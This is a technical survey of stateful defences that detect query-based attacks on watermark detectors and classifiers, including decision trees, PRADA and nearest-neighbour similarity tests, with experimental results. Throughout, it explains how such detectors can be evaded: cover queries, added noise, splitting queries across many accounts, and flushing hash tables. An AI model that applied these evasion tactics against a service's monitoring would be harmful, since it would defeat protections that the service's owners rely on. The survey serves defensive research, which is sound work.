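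An attacker could also try to evade the test by adding noise to every blend, so that the queries no longer lie close to a line. In the invented 512 × 512 example, where pixels have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, any signal-to-noise ratio above about 1.01 satisfies the bound for a batch of 1,000 queries. To get below that ratio, the attacker would have to add noise almost as strong as the image itself. This noise would randomly shift each query's correlation with the watermark by about 25,000, roughly a tenth of the distance between a typical marked and a typical unmarked image. After three halvings, the bisection would be following the noise unless the attacker averaged over many repetitions.

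### Three aligned queries among 300

Tondi and colleagues first tested the statistics on artificial signals that followed their model exactly. Each attacking batch contained three aligned queries, with the third midway between the other two, and the rest were cover queries. Error rates fell as the signals gained components and rose as the batches grew, consistent with the theory. In most settings the determinant did worst, followed by sphericity and then the smallest eigenvalue, and the idealised detector did best. The smallest eigenvalue was also the most sensitive to its conditions, and it fell behind the other two practical tests when a batch had nearly as many queries as the signals had components.

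As expected, detection depended on the signal-to-noise ratio. For 80 queries with 100 components each, the idealised detector is guaranteed in theory to succeed above a ratio of about 1.73. At a ratio of 1.2, the three practical tests did little better than guessing.

The most demanding test hid three aligned queries among 297 cover queries, with 400 components and a ratio of 10. Tondi and colleagues conclude that their metadetectors can find the aligned queries even in this test, so an attacker must spread the search over a great many queries to escape detection. The calculations above support this conclusion much better for the smallest eigenvalue than for the determinant. Tondi and colleagues also point out that 400 components is few for a watermarked image, and more would make detection easier.

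### Blocks of real photographs

For a more realistic test, Tondi and colleagues used UCID, a collection of 1,338 uncompressed photographs of 512 × 384 pixels. They converted the photographs to greyscale, cut them into square blocks, discarded the 5 per cent of blocks with the lowest variance and treated each remaining block as a separate image. An attacking batch of eight queries contained four cover queries, one marked and one unmarked block as the ends of the line, and two blends of those two blocks from a bisection, rounded to whole grey levels.

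They measured the separation between honest and attacking batches with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two histograms. It is zero if the histograms are identical and ln 2, about 0.69 nats, if they do not overlap. The last two columns of the table convert the values for the smallest eigenvalue into errors, using standard bounds from information theory and assuming that half of all batches are attacks.

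| Block size | Components L | Divergence (nats) | Lowest possible share of batches misjudged | Highest possible share under the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 0.15 | 23% | 39% |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 0.20 | 19–20% | 35–36% |
| 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 0.26 | 16% | 31% |

These are poor results for a batch in which half of the queries lie on one line. Under the Gaussian model, even 256 components would separate such batches almost perfectly. Larger batches gave worse results. With blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, the divergence for the determinant fell from about 0.18 for eight queries to 0.05 for 24.

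The experiment's design is part of the explanation. Tondi and colleagues chose small blocks partly so that the histograms would overlap enough to compare methods. The divergence rises with block size, so whole photographs should give better results, but the experiments stop at 4,096 pixels, and a sixteenfold increase in block size raised the divergence by only 0.11 nats.

Rounding the blends to whole grey levels adds a variance of only about 1/12, whereas a block with any visible detail has a variance in the tens or hundreds. The signals on the line should therefore cancel almost completely, so noise in the blends cannot be the main cause. The problem probably comes from honest batches, which differ from the model in two respects.

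Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a block contains far fewer independent values than pixels. For example, a few numbers can describe a patch of sky that brightens steadily from left to right. Two such patches from different photographs may be nearly proportional, so subtracting a scaled copy of one from the other leaves almost nothing, even though no attacker has blended them.

In the model, every honest query also has the same variance, but real blocks range from nearly blank walls to dense foliage. The smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed the variance of the flattest block in the batch, so one blank wall among eight honest blocks looks much like an attack. Tondi and colleagues therefore discarded the flattest blocks, and they expect the problem not to arise with full images. A defender could also rescale all queries to the same variance first, but neighbouring pixels would still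 resemble each other.

Tondi and colleagues conclude that their qualitative findings also hold for real images, and the effects of block size and batch size support this conclusion. However, the extremely low error rates do not hold for real images.

### A transfer nobody seems to have tried

In 2018, Quiring and colleagues suggested that line-search detection could be transferred from watermarking to machine learning, but they did not try it. No work published since then appears to have tested it on a learned classifier.

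Attackers of classifiers search along lines. *SurFree* (2020), a paper on attacking image classifiers, notes that in 1997 watermarking researchers were already using binary search to reach the boundary. It also describes HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the classifier's chosen label, as very similar to the Blind Newton attack.

Researchers who protect neural networks have mostly compared queries for similarity rather than testing whether they lie on one line. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes most existing stateful defences as comparing each new query with individual earlier ones, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) discusses defences of this type alongside a boundary count. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani came closest to a line test in *Mind the Gap* (2025). Their detector compares the directions of successive changes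 between queries, but they cite none of the work on watermark metadetectors.

The line-search test should in some ways be easier to transfer to classifiers than the boundary count, because it does not need the classifier's confidence or any margin around the boundary. The detector uses the watermark in the matrix calculation only when it subtracts each query's estimated mark, and a classifier's owner could subtract each query's ordinary average instead. The watermark's strength hardly matters. On the UCID blocks, the divergence for the determinant was 0.1780 with a watermark of one grey level and 0.1781 with ten.

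Whether the test would detect an attack depends on how much of the attack takes place along lines. Park and colleagues measured this for six attacks, each limited to 5,000 queries, on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel colour photographs.

| Attack | Share of queries spent on line search |
|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 28.14% |
| HopSkipJump | 3.93% |
| Boundary Attack | 0.50% |
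| Sign-Flip | 0.19% |
| NES | 0% |
| SimBA | 0% |

These attacks spend most of their queries on small changes around one image, which show the direction in which the classifier's answer changes fastest. The test can still work when line searches make up a small share of the queries, because the searches come in bursts. For HopSkipJump, the share is 3.93 per cent, or about 197 of 5,000 queries. At the precision that Park and colleagues set, one bisection takes about 13 halvings, so the attack would contain roughly 15 bursts of 13 queries on a line. A metadetector that examined every run of 20 consecutive queries would have many aligned queries to work with. NES and SimBA have no line search to detect.

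The covariance statistics might still detect these two attacks, because many small changes around one image produce nearly identical queries, which make the covariance matrix nearly singular. But the metadetector would then be working as a similarity test, so it would also tend to raise a false alarm when an honest user submits successive frames of a video.

The UCID experiment is the closest available evidence on how images from honest users would behave. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, between the two larger block sizes, where the divergence was 0.20 and 0.26 nats. Whole scenes reduced to 32 × 32 pixels probably contain more detail than blocks cut from large photographs, so the results might be better, but only an experiment with ordinary classifier traffic could confirm this.

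Models that work on tabular data present a different difficulty. If a model that assesses loan applications uses ten features per applicant, the covariance statistics could handle batches of fewer than ten queries. Some features, such as occupation, have no midpoint between two values, so an attacker could not blend two applicants exactly and would have to search in some other way.

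## Carrying the boundary count over to learned models

Quiring and colleagues added a boundary count to decision trees to stop attackers from copying the trees. This appears to be the only published experiment that deliberately took a metadetector from watermarking and ran it on a classifier. Researchers who protect neural networks have developed related tests without starting from watermarking.

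### Copying a tree leaf by leaf

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of comparisons, such as whether an applicant's income is below £30,000. Every path ends at a leaf, which holds the label. Each leaf covers a box in feature space.

In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues showed how to copy the decision trees that BigML, an online machine-learning service, ran for its customers. BigML returned a confidence score with each label. The score depends on which leaf a query reaches, so an attacker can use it to identify the leaf.

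Suppose a lender's tree has three leaves. It refuses applicants who earn less than £30,000 (confidence 0.81), refuses those who earn more but are under 25 (0.93), and accepts everyone else (0.88). The attacker submits a 40-year-old who earns £50,000 and receives "accept, 0.88". Changing only the income to zero returns "refuse, 0.81". There must be a boundary between the two incomes, and bisection finds it to the nearest pound in 16 queries. The highest possible income returns 0.88 again, and because the leaf is a box, no boundary can lie between that income and £50,000.

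The attacker then goes back to £50,000 and varies the age, which reveals the boundary at 25 and the third leaf. The attacker repeats this for each new leaf until there are none left to explore, which produces a complete copy of the tree. The other features have to stay fixed during each search, because otherwise the attacker might miss a leaf. In the experiments of Quiring and colleagues, the attack took between 23 and 118 queries per leaf on average.

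### Where the margin comes from

Quiring and colleagues set the margins one leaf at a time. They estimate how densely the leaf's training records are spread along each feature using kernel density estimation, which replaces every record with a small smooth bump and adds up the bumps. The margin extends inwards from the edge of the leaf, through the values where this density is below a chosen limit.

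In the lender's tree, if few accepted applicants earn less than £34,000, the margin on income might run from £30,000 to £34,000. If many of them earn £31,000, the margin might stop at £30,500. The bisection above comes within £4,000 of the boundary by its fourth query and within £500 by its seventh. Even the narrow margin therefore catches at least ten of the 16 queries, provided the neighbouring leaf has a similar margin for queries on its side of the boundary.

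This construction controls how often honest queries fall in a margin. A hit now means that a query is both near a boundary and in a region with few training records, whereas a watermark detector's margin depends only on distance to the boundary.

For each leaf, the metadetector computes the share of queries that fell in the margin. It then averages these shares over all the leaves and raises an alarm if the average exceeds 0.3, a threshold that Quiring and colleagues chose by cross-validation, which means trying out values on data held back for the purpose. (The 2018 version of the paper describes the ratio slightly differently, as queries inside the margin against queries outside it. A leaf with three queries inside and seven outside would then score 0.43 instead of 0.30. Both versions give the same threshold and the same results, so the calculation itself probably did not change.)

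### Five small trees

Quiring and colleagues used five public datasets. They used half of each dataset to train the tree and set the margins, and the other half to simulate an honest user's queries. They repeated the experiment five times and report averages. The table compares the undefended tree with one that blocks all access after an alarm.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Leaves | Queries to copy the undefended tree | Queries before blocking | Leaves copied before blocking |
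|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 4.6 | 108 | 38 | 9% |
| Carseats | 400 | 8 | 13.2 | 871 | 148 | 20% |
| College | 777 | 17 | 18.8 | 2,216 | 244 | 10% |
| Orange Juice | 1,070 | 11 | 59.0 | 4,804 | 846 | 20% |
| Wine Quality | 1,599 | 11 | 89.4 | 9,615 | 978 | 11% |

The attack copied every tree completely without the defence, but with it the attacker recovered at most a fifth of the leaves, and for Iris less than half a leaf on average. Quiring and colleagues also tried giving random answers after the alarm instead of blocking access. The attack then recovered no further leaves, even after a million queries, because the false answers kept it searching for boundaries that did not exist.

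After a complete honest sequence, the average share never exceeded 0.2 in any dataset. The false-positive rate, defined here as the share of honest users flagged as attackers, was therefore zero. But five datasets and five repetitions make only 25 honest users, and no alarms among 25 users is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 per cent. The honest queries also came from the same dataset as the training records, and queries from customers who differ from those records would fall in the sparse margins more often.

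In the watermarking examples, a boundary count over batches of 20 queries could detect an attack within the first batch, whereas detection took 846 queries on the Orange Juice tree. The averaging probably explains the delay. In a tree with 59 leaves, each leaf has a weight of 1/59, so the attacker has to explore much of the tree before the average changes much.

The averaging also leaves a gap. An applicant who only wants to know how much income to claim needs a single bisection, whose 16 queries fall in a few leaves at most. On a tree with 59 leaves, two leaves that receive only margin queries add at most 0.034 to the average. If honest traffic keeps the average at 0.2 or below, there is no alarm. As designed, the metadetector protects against copying the tree but does little to stop someone finding an adversarial example. A separate count for each leaf would close the gap, but with about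 nine honest queries per leaf in the larger datasets, chance alone would produce many false alarms.

### Forty cover queries for each attacking one

Quiring and colleagues next let the attacker send 40 cover queries for every attacking query. In each cover query, every feature had a random value within its range. The third column below shows the estimated number of attacking queries, which is the total number of queries divided by 41.

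| Dataset | Total queries | Attacking queries | Attacking queries before blocking, without cover | Leaves copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4,412 | about 108 | 38 | 100% |
| Carseats | 15,156 | about 370 | 148 | 46% |
| College | 8,974 | about 219 | 244 | 8% |
| Orange Juice | 86,354 | about 2,106 | 846 | 48% |
| Wine Quality | 37,406 | about 912 | 978 | 11% |

The 2018 text says this attack still cannot extract the whole tree, and the 2021 dissertation repeats the claim. But the figures show that on Iris the attacker copied every leaf with the same 108 searching queries as before. The 2017 version is more accurate because it limits the claim to the larger datasets.

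For College and Wine Quality, the attacker made slightly fewer useful queries before the alarm with cover queries than without them. Quiring and colleagues give two reasons why good cover is hard to produce. An attacker who does not know the training data cannot tell where the margins are, and the cover has to reach almost every leaf, because a harmless query lowers the share only in the leaf where it lands. The way the margins are built suggests another reason. Random values often fall where real records are rare, and the margins include such places near a boundary, so some of the cover queries probably counted as hits themselves.

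Realistic cover queries work much better. In a further test, the attacker knew part of the training data and used those records as cover.

| Dataset | 30% known, 1 cover query | 30% known, 5 cover queries | 10% known, 40 cover queries | 30% known, 40 cover queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 21% | 89% | 76% | 94% |
| Carseats | 28% | 69% | 50% | 97% |
| College | 12% | 28% | 29% | 85% |
| Orange Juice | 29% | 88% | 46% | 100% |
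| Wine Quality | 22% | 88% | 43% | 100% |

Each cell of the table gives the percentage of leaves the attacker copies before the alarm, and cover queries are counted per attacking query. With 30 per cent of the training data and 40 cover queries, the attacker copies between 85 and 100 per cent of the leaves. With a single cover query, the defence works almost as well as with none.

A rough calculation gives similar figures. Suppose every attacking query and a fifth of the cover queries fall in a margin, and both kinds reach all leaves evenly. With c cover queries for each attacking one, the average share of queries in a margin is (1 + 0.2c)/(1 + c), which falls to 0.3 at c = 7. Five cover queries should then be slightly too few and 40 more than enough, as the table shows for most of the datasets. When the attacker knows only a tenth of the records, 40 cover queries work less well, presumably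 because many leaves then get no cover. For Iris, a tenth of the training half is seven or eight flowers, and random values worked better than those records.

This attacker hardly needs leaked records, although Quiring and colleagues present the attacker as unusually well informed. The honest user in the experiment submitted records that were not in the tree's training data, and these stayed outside the margins often enough to keep the average at 0.2 or below, so any genuine records from the same population should make good cover. For Wine Quality, 30 per cent of the training half is about 240 records, which someone in the wine trade could probably collect.

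Disguising the attack with 40 cover queries for each attacking one raises the number of queries needed to copy the Wine Quality tree from 9,615 to about 394,000. At one query a second, the attack takes four and a half days instead of under three hours. The increase would matter to the attacker if the service charged for each query or limited the number per day.

### How far one experiment reaches

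The largest tree tested had about 89 leaves, and the largest dataset had 1,599 records. The tests used only one extraction attack, which depends on the confidence scores. A service could disrupt this attack without a metadetector by rounding or withholding the scores, although its customers would lose information they may want.

Quiring and colleagues say the defence also suits other models whose boundary an attacker has to locate, such as a support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. They did not test this. A linear support vector machine would be the easiest next step, because an input's distance from its boundary has the same simple formula as in the correlation detector. A neural network has no boxes in which to estimate a margin feature by feature, and the density of a single pixel's values means little for an image.

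The doctoral dissertation *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space* (Quiring, 2021) repeats the experiment with the same numbers and adds no other model. It also describes Zheng and colleagues' related defence against model extraction, which gives random answers whenever a query lies within a margin around the boundary. This defence is stateless because it keeps no count of those queries.

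Quiring notes that an attack by Kalker on watermark detectors gets around such randomised zones. The attack queries points on a circle around a boundary point and averages their directions according to the detector's answers to estimate which way the boundary faces. Most of the circle lies outside the randomised zone, so the random answers barely affect the estimate. The same geometry should help against a boundary count, since queries outside the margin add no hits. However, the attacker still has to find the centre of the circle by a search that ends near the boundary.

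### Two nearly equal probabilities

A neural network that classifies images usually computes a probability for every class and reports the class with the highest one. If p₁(x) is the highest probability for an image x and p₂(x) the second highest, the two are equal exactly on the boundary between those classes. A defender can therefore treat an image as close to the boundary if

p₁(x) ≈ p₂(x)

The defender can run this check even if the service tells its users nothing except the label, because the network computes the probabilities anyway.

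However, the same gap between the two probabilities can correspond to different distances from the boundary. In a network with two classes, the gap equals tanh(z/2), where z is the difference between the two raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. Suppose z changes by 10 for each unit of distance near one image and by 1 near another. At a tenth of a unit from the boundary, the gap is 0.46 for the first image and 0.05 for the second. A rule that counts every gap below 0.1 would count only the second, though both images are equally close to the boundary. A correlation detector avoids this problem because its output changes at the same rate everywhere.

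The proxy should still register most of the queries in a bisection. If z falls steadily from 10 to −10 along the line between two images, the seventh query and all later ones are certain to have a gap below 0.1. A search of 20 queries then produces at least 14 hits.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, by Lee, Fang and Chang, describes a defence based on this proxy, called Boundary Detection. It keeps a record for each account and flags those that submit many queries with nearly equal top probabilities, which makes it a closeness-to-the-boundary test for neural networks. They credit the defence to a 2022 paper by Li, Zhang, Yin and Liu, *Decision-based adversarial attack with frequency mixup*, which also proposed an attack designed to evade a similarity-based detector.

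Lee, Fang and Chang cite neither the watermark metadetectors nor the decision-tree experiment. They write that, to their knowledge, Boundary Detection is the only earlier method that uses a classifier's probabilities to recognise an attack from a sequence of queries. Their experiments compare a new detector with a similarity-based one but not with Boundary Detection, so they give no error rates for it.

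They do object that an attacker with several accounts can divide the queries among them. They add that the alarm may come too late, because someone who has reached the boundary is already close to an adversarial example and can finish the attack from another account or on a substitute model.

The delay matters more for some attacks than for others. Some attacks use the model's probabilities and start from an unaltered photograph, well inside its class. They lower the probability of the correct label step by step and succeed as soon as they cross the boundary. A boundary count would register few hits before then, so the objection is convincing for these attacks.

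Attacks that use only the label work differently. HopSkipJump, for example, starts from a misclassified image that looks nothing like the original photograph, finds the boundary by bisection, and then moves along it towards the original. Lee, Fang and Chang report that HopSkipJump needed about 20,000 to 24,000 queries against an undefended classifier, and that the Boundary Attack, which also uses only the label, needed about 30,000 to 35,000. An alarm after the first 50 hits would come very early in such a search, while the image was still badly distorted.

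If nearly every query counts as a hit and the service closes an account after 50 hits, an attacker who divides 20,000 queries among accounts would need about 400 of them. Opening that many is difficult where each account requires a bank card, but not where accounts are free and anonymous.

It is not yet known how often honest users' queries would fall near the boundary under this test. A handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9 has nearly equal top probabilities no matter who submits it, and a customer whose photographs are dark or blurred may submit many such images. Quiring and colleagues could set their margins around the training records, but the owner of a neural network who uses the proxy has to measure how often ordinary users submit ambiguous images. Neither the tree experiment nor the work of Lee, Fang and Chang includes this measurement.

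### PRADA and the shape of the distances

A boundary count is less suited to detecting attacks that extract neural networks. These attacks train a substitute model on the target's outputs and use it to choose further queries. One method by Tramèr and colleagues looks for points close to the substitute's boundary, but these may be far from the target's boundary while the substitute is still a poor copy.

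In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) therefore built a detector that instead tests whether the distances between each new query and the client's earlier ones follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). They expect the distances between honest queries to be roughly normal, because the distance between two random points in a bounded space is close to normal. An attacker who generates images by a fixed recipe produces distances that cluster at certain values.

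In an attack by Papernot and colleagues, for example, the attacker starts with a small set of genuine images and trains a first substitute on the target's answers. The attacker then creates a new image from each old one by making every pixel slightly lighter or darker, in the direction that most increases the substitute's error. Papernot and colleagues changed each pixel by a tenth of the brightness range. For an MNIST digit, which has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, the distance between the old and new images is then 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, or a little less if some pixels are already fully black or white. The distances therefore cluster at about 2.8, forming a spike that a bell curve doesn't have.

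The detector works as follows for each client:

1. It notes the class that the model assigned to the new query and finds the nearest stored query of that class.
2. It adds this distance to a list. If the distance is large enough, it also stores the query itself for later comparisons.
3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, it sets aside those more than three standard deviations from the average and applies the Shapiro-Wilk test to the rest.
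4. It raises an alarm if the result W is below a threshold δ.

W lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for normally distributed values. The formula is

W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the average and the aᵢ are constants that depend on the values to be expected from a normal distribution.

The theoretical argument applies only loosely to the detector. It concerns the distance between two random points, whereas the detector uses the distance to the nearest of many stored points, which need not be normally distributed even for honest users. Whether it is close enough to normal has to be tested empirically, and the data differ between models.

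Juuti and colleagues tested the detector on a classifier for MNIST digits and on one for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They ran the two earlier attacks and two of their own, T-RND and COLOR. COLOR applied only to the traffic signs. The table gives the number of queries each attack made before the detector raised an alarm.

| Classifier and threshold | False-positive rate | Tramèr | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR |
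|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, δ = 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | – |
| GTSRB, δ = 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| GTSRB, δ = 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| GTSRB, δ = 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out image sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

The false-positive rate here is the share of batches of 50 honest queries with at least one alarm. Each simulated client sent 6,000 queries, or 120 batches, so a rate of 0.6 per cent means about 0.7 flagged batches per client on average. A service that closes an account at the first alarm would therefore close much more than 0.6 per cent of honest accounts.

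The image sequences imitate a car that approaches a road sign and photographs it 30 times. Pictures of the same sign are close together and pictures of different signs are far apart, so the distances do not form a bell curve. T-RND takes such large steps that its distances resemble those between genuine traffic signs, so the defender cannot set the threshold to catch T-RND without causing many false alarms on these honest sequences. Juuti and colleagues concede that the detector may not be reliable in every setting.

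The detector reacts when an attack switches to a different kind of query. Papernot's attack began with 100 genuine digits or 430 genuine traffic signs, then switched to artificial images. The alarm came 20 queries after the switch for the digits and immediately for the traffic signs. Tramèr's attack switched from random images to its search for the boundary after about 5,000 queries, and the alarm followed 20 to 560 queries later. The alarm therefore comes too late to protect whatever the attacker learned from genuine images before the switch.

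Juuti and colleagues also estimated how many cover queries would hide the attacks. An attacker who knows the detector and its threshold adds queries that fill in the missing parts of the bell curve, which takes between three and ten cover queries for each attacking one. Papernot's attack on the digits would grow from 1,600 queries to almost 16,000. The estimate is a lower bound, because it assumes that the attacker can produce an image at any desired distance. Adding random noise to genuine images did not control the distance well enough to evade the detector.

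As with the boundary count for trees, the defence mainly increases the number of queries an attacker needs. The increase is smaller here than the 40 cover queries in the tree experiment, but the two are not directly comparable, since seven might have been enough for many of the trees.

### Two lines of work that missed each other

Juuti and colleagues derive the detector from the geometry of random points and do not mention watermark detectors. To their knowledge, it was the first generic technique for detecting model extraction, one suited to any kind of model and input data. Quiring and colleagues had published their defence a year earlier, in the 2017 version of their paper, but had tested it only on trees.

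The neglect seems to have been mutual. Quiring's 2021 dissertation discusses stateful defences but names only one example from machine learning, the similarity-based detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner, although *PRADA* had been public for three years by then.

Newer extraction attacks show the weakness of relying on the shape of the distances. *ES Attack* (2020) describes an attack that uses only artificially generated images. On MNIST it submitted 300,000 images in its first five rounds, and PRADA flagged none of them. *ES Attack* attributes this to distances too small for PRADA to detect, since the images start out as normally distributed noise. Small distances alone cannot be the reason, because W does not change when all the distances shrink proportionally. More probably, the images all come from the same process, so their distances form a single bell curve without the spikes that would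 trigger the detector. *ES Attack* also judges PRADA too slow for a commercial service.

*D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a newer defence against model stealing, traces the problem to an assumption about the attacker. PRADA works against attacks such as Papernot's, which mix genuine images with artificial ones from a different distribution. An attacker who draws every query from one large collection of ordinary photographs never makes the switch from genuine to artificial images that set off the alarm in the original tests.

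Making answers less informative cannot fully replace detection. A service can distort its probabilities without changing the most likely label, but *D-ADD* notes that this gives almost no protection against an attacker who uses only that label. *D-ADD* therefore treats detecting malicious queries as crucial. It says that the newest attacks aim to reproduce a model's behaviour, and that effective, easily deployed protection against them is an unsolved problem.

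## Detecting near-duplicate queries

PRADA analyses the overall pattern of distances among a client's queries, whereas a similarity test only checks whether a query is nearly identical to an earlier one. This requires a quick way to recognise variants of one input among thousands or millions of stored queries. Venturini proposed one for watermark detectors in 2005. Similarity tests for neural networks followed from 2019 and are now the main type of stateful defence for these models.

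### A verifier with a hash table

Venturini (2005), in *Oracle Attacks and Covert Channels*, studied watermarks that certify an image as unaltered. Such a watermark survives mild processing but not substantial changes to the image. A verification program reports "intact" if it finds the watermark and "altered" if it doesn't. To pass off a changed image as intact, an attacker alters a genuine image heavily enough that the program reports "altered", then makes one small change after another until the program accepts an image quite different from the original.

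Venturini treated the program's answers as a covert channel, a route by which information leaks out although the designer never planned it. The leak per unit of time is

I(w; r | α) / μ

where w is the watermark, r is the submitted picture and α is the sequence of answers. The numerator, the mutual information, measures how much r reveals about w to someone who has these answers. The denominator μ is the average time the program takes to answer. Random answers reduce the numerator, and slow answers increase the denominator. Both are a nuisance to honest users, so Venturini restricted them to queries that resemble recent ones.

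To recognise these, the program stores a short hash, or fingerprint, of every query in a table. If the hash of a new query is close enough to a stored one, the program reacts in one of three ways, depending on the version:

- It answers at random.
- It gives the true answer after a delay.
- It answers at random after a delay.

If no stored hash is close, the program gives its normal answer without delay. Venturini had proposed the delay a year earlier, in *Counteracting Oracle attacks* (2004).

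### Hashes that tolerate small changes

Cryptographic hashes cannot identify near-duplicate queries, because changing one bit of the input changes about half of the output. Locality-sensitive hashing gives similar inputs similar hashes. Venturini used a method from a 2002 paper by Charikar. The program draws a random vector with one entry per pixel, multiplies each pixel value by the matching entry and adds up the products. It records a 1 if the sum is zero or more and a 0 if it is negative. Each additional random vector adds another bit to the hash.

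If θ is the angle between two images, measured in radians, any given bit of their hashes agrees with probability

1 − θ/π

An invented example with two-pixel images and four random vectors shows the effect.

| Random vector | Image (3, 1) | Image (3, 1.2) | Image (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the image (3, 1) and the vector (1, −2), the sum is 3 − 2 = 1, which is positive, so the bit is 1. The images (3, 1) and (3, 1.2) are about three degrees apart, so each bit has a 2 per cent chance of differing, and both images hash to 1010. The image (−1, 3) is at a right angle to (3, 1), so half of the bits should differ on average, and here two of the four do.

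Longer hashes separate images much better. Suppose each hash has 64 bits, and two hashes match if they differ in at most eight bits. In the invented 512 × 512 example, where pixel values vary independently around zero, two unrelated images are almost exactly at right angles, so their hashes match by accident about once in 3.6 billion comparisons.

When an attacker bisects the line between two such images, successive blends soon resemble each other. The second query differs from the first in about nine bits, which is borderline. The third differs from the second in about four bits, so the program will usually detect the search by the third query. If it answers at random from that query on, the attacker has located the boundary only to within a quarter of the line.

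These figures hold only if the designer centres the pixel values around zero by subtracting the average brightness before hashing. Raw brightness values are never negative, so all image vectors point in roughly the same direction. With an average brightness of 128 and a standard deviation of 50, two unrelated images are only about 30 degrees apart, and roughly a quarter of such pairs would match.

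Venturini's table places similar hashes at neighbouring addresses, so a search takes about the same time however many hashes the table holds. But two hashes that differ only in their first bit would lie half the table apart. One remedy is to divide the 64 bits into nine groups and look up each group separately. If at most eight bits differ, at least one group must match exactly.

### Two propositions and no experiment

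Venturini sketched proofs that the modified program's answers leak less information during an attack than those of the unmodified program, and that the modified program is practically as reliable as the original when nobody is attacking. The paper reports no experiments, error rates or running times.

The claim about reliability holds only if very few honest queries match a stored hash, which is doubtful for a verification service. If someone checks the same intact photograph twice, the version with random answers would report it as altered half the time on the second check. If many people use one website to check a popular picture, everyone after the first would get a random answer for as long as the table holds the picture's hash.

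The version that only delays its answers avoids this problem because it still returns its true output. However, the delay slows an attack without stopping it. At ten seconds per query, the 330,000 queries in one round of the Blind Newton attack on a 128 × 128 image would take about 38 days.

The table also has a limited size, so the program must eventually delete old hashes. Venturini notes that the modified program behaves differently only if a similar query arrives before the old hash is deleted, and the defender keeps the table's size secret. An attacker who guesses the size can wait, or send enough unrelated pictures to push the old hashes out.

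### Fifty nearest neighbours

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a similarity test for an image-classification service where each user has an account and receives only a label for each query. The defence cancels an account when it detects an attack, so the attacker has to open another. Chen and colleagues therefore measured an attack's difficulty by the number of detections before it succeeded, since each detection uses up an account.

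A stateful defence needs a similarity measure that an attacker cannot easily disturb. The distance between pixel values is a poor choice because it can be large for two pictures that look almost the same. Raising each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image a distance of 0.05 × √3,072 = 2.77 but only makes it look slightly brighter.

Chen and colleagues instead trained an encoder, a small neural network that turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. Each training step used two pairs of images and reduced the quantity

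L = ‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the encodings of an image and an altered copy of it, and e₃ and e₄ are those of two different images. The first part of the formula pulls the encodings of an image and its copy together. The second part pushes the encodings of different images apart until their distance reaches m, which Chen and colleagues set at √10. Two different images at a squared distance of 4 add a penalty of 6, and those at a squared distance of 10 or more add none. The alterations included adding noise, shifting, rotating, cropping, brightening and lowering the contrast.

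The detector works as follows for each account:

1. It encodes the new query.
2. It finds the 50 stored queries whose encodings are nearest.
3. It averages the 50 distances.
4. It raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold, and then clears the account's history.

The threshold is the value at which the detector would flag 0.1 per cent of the training images if someone submitted the whole training set in random order. Comparing each query with more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false-positive rate, so attackers have to make their queries more different from each other. This advantage levels off at around 50 neighbours. Using more neighbours also delays the first possible alarm, because the detector needs that many stored queries before it can flag anything.

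The false-positive rate here is the share of honest queries that the detector flags. At 0.1 per cent, an honest customer would trigger one false alarm per thousand queries on average, and would lose the account at the first one. The actual rate would be lower for an account with a short history, since a query has fewer close neighbours among a few hundred images than among the whole training set. It could be much higher for customers who submit many similar pictures. Chen and colleagues accept that a service may need a lower rate.

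### Detections by attack

The experiments used a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92 per cent accuracy. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave a wrong label to an image in which no pixel value differed from the original by more than 0.05. For every attack in the table except the last, the wrong label also had to match one chosen at random beforehand. NES tests many small random changes around one image, and the Boundary Attack moves along the decision boundary, as HopSkipJump does.

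Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and altered each query to make it look less like the others. Some changed the brightness, and some used an auto-encoder, a neural network trained to produce varied copies that keep the original's label. The last column of the table gives the average number of queries divided by the average number of detections.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections | Queries per detection |
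|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary Attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| NES, small brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 |
| NES, larger brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 51 |
| NES, auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Boundary Attack, brightness changes | 2% | 24,100 | 473 | 51 |
| Boundary Attack, auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 143 |
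| Substitute model trained on the target's answers | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

The detector needs at least 51 queries per detection, because it must store 50 before it can flag one, and it clears its history after each alarm. It therefore flagged the unmodified attacks almost as often as its design allows. The difference between 288 and 6,377 detections comes entirely from the length of the attacks. At the same detection rate, an attack of 500 queries would raise nine alarms, and an attack of 50 queries would raise none.

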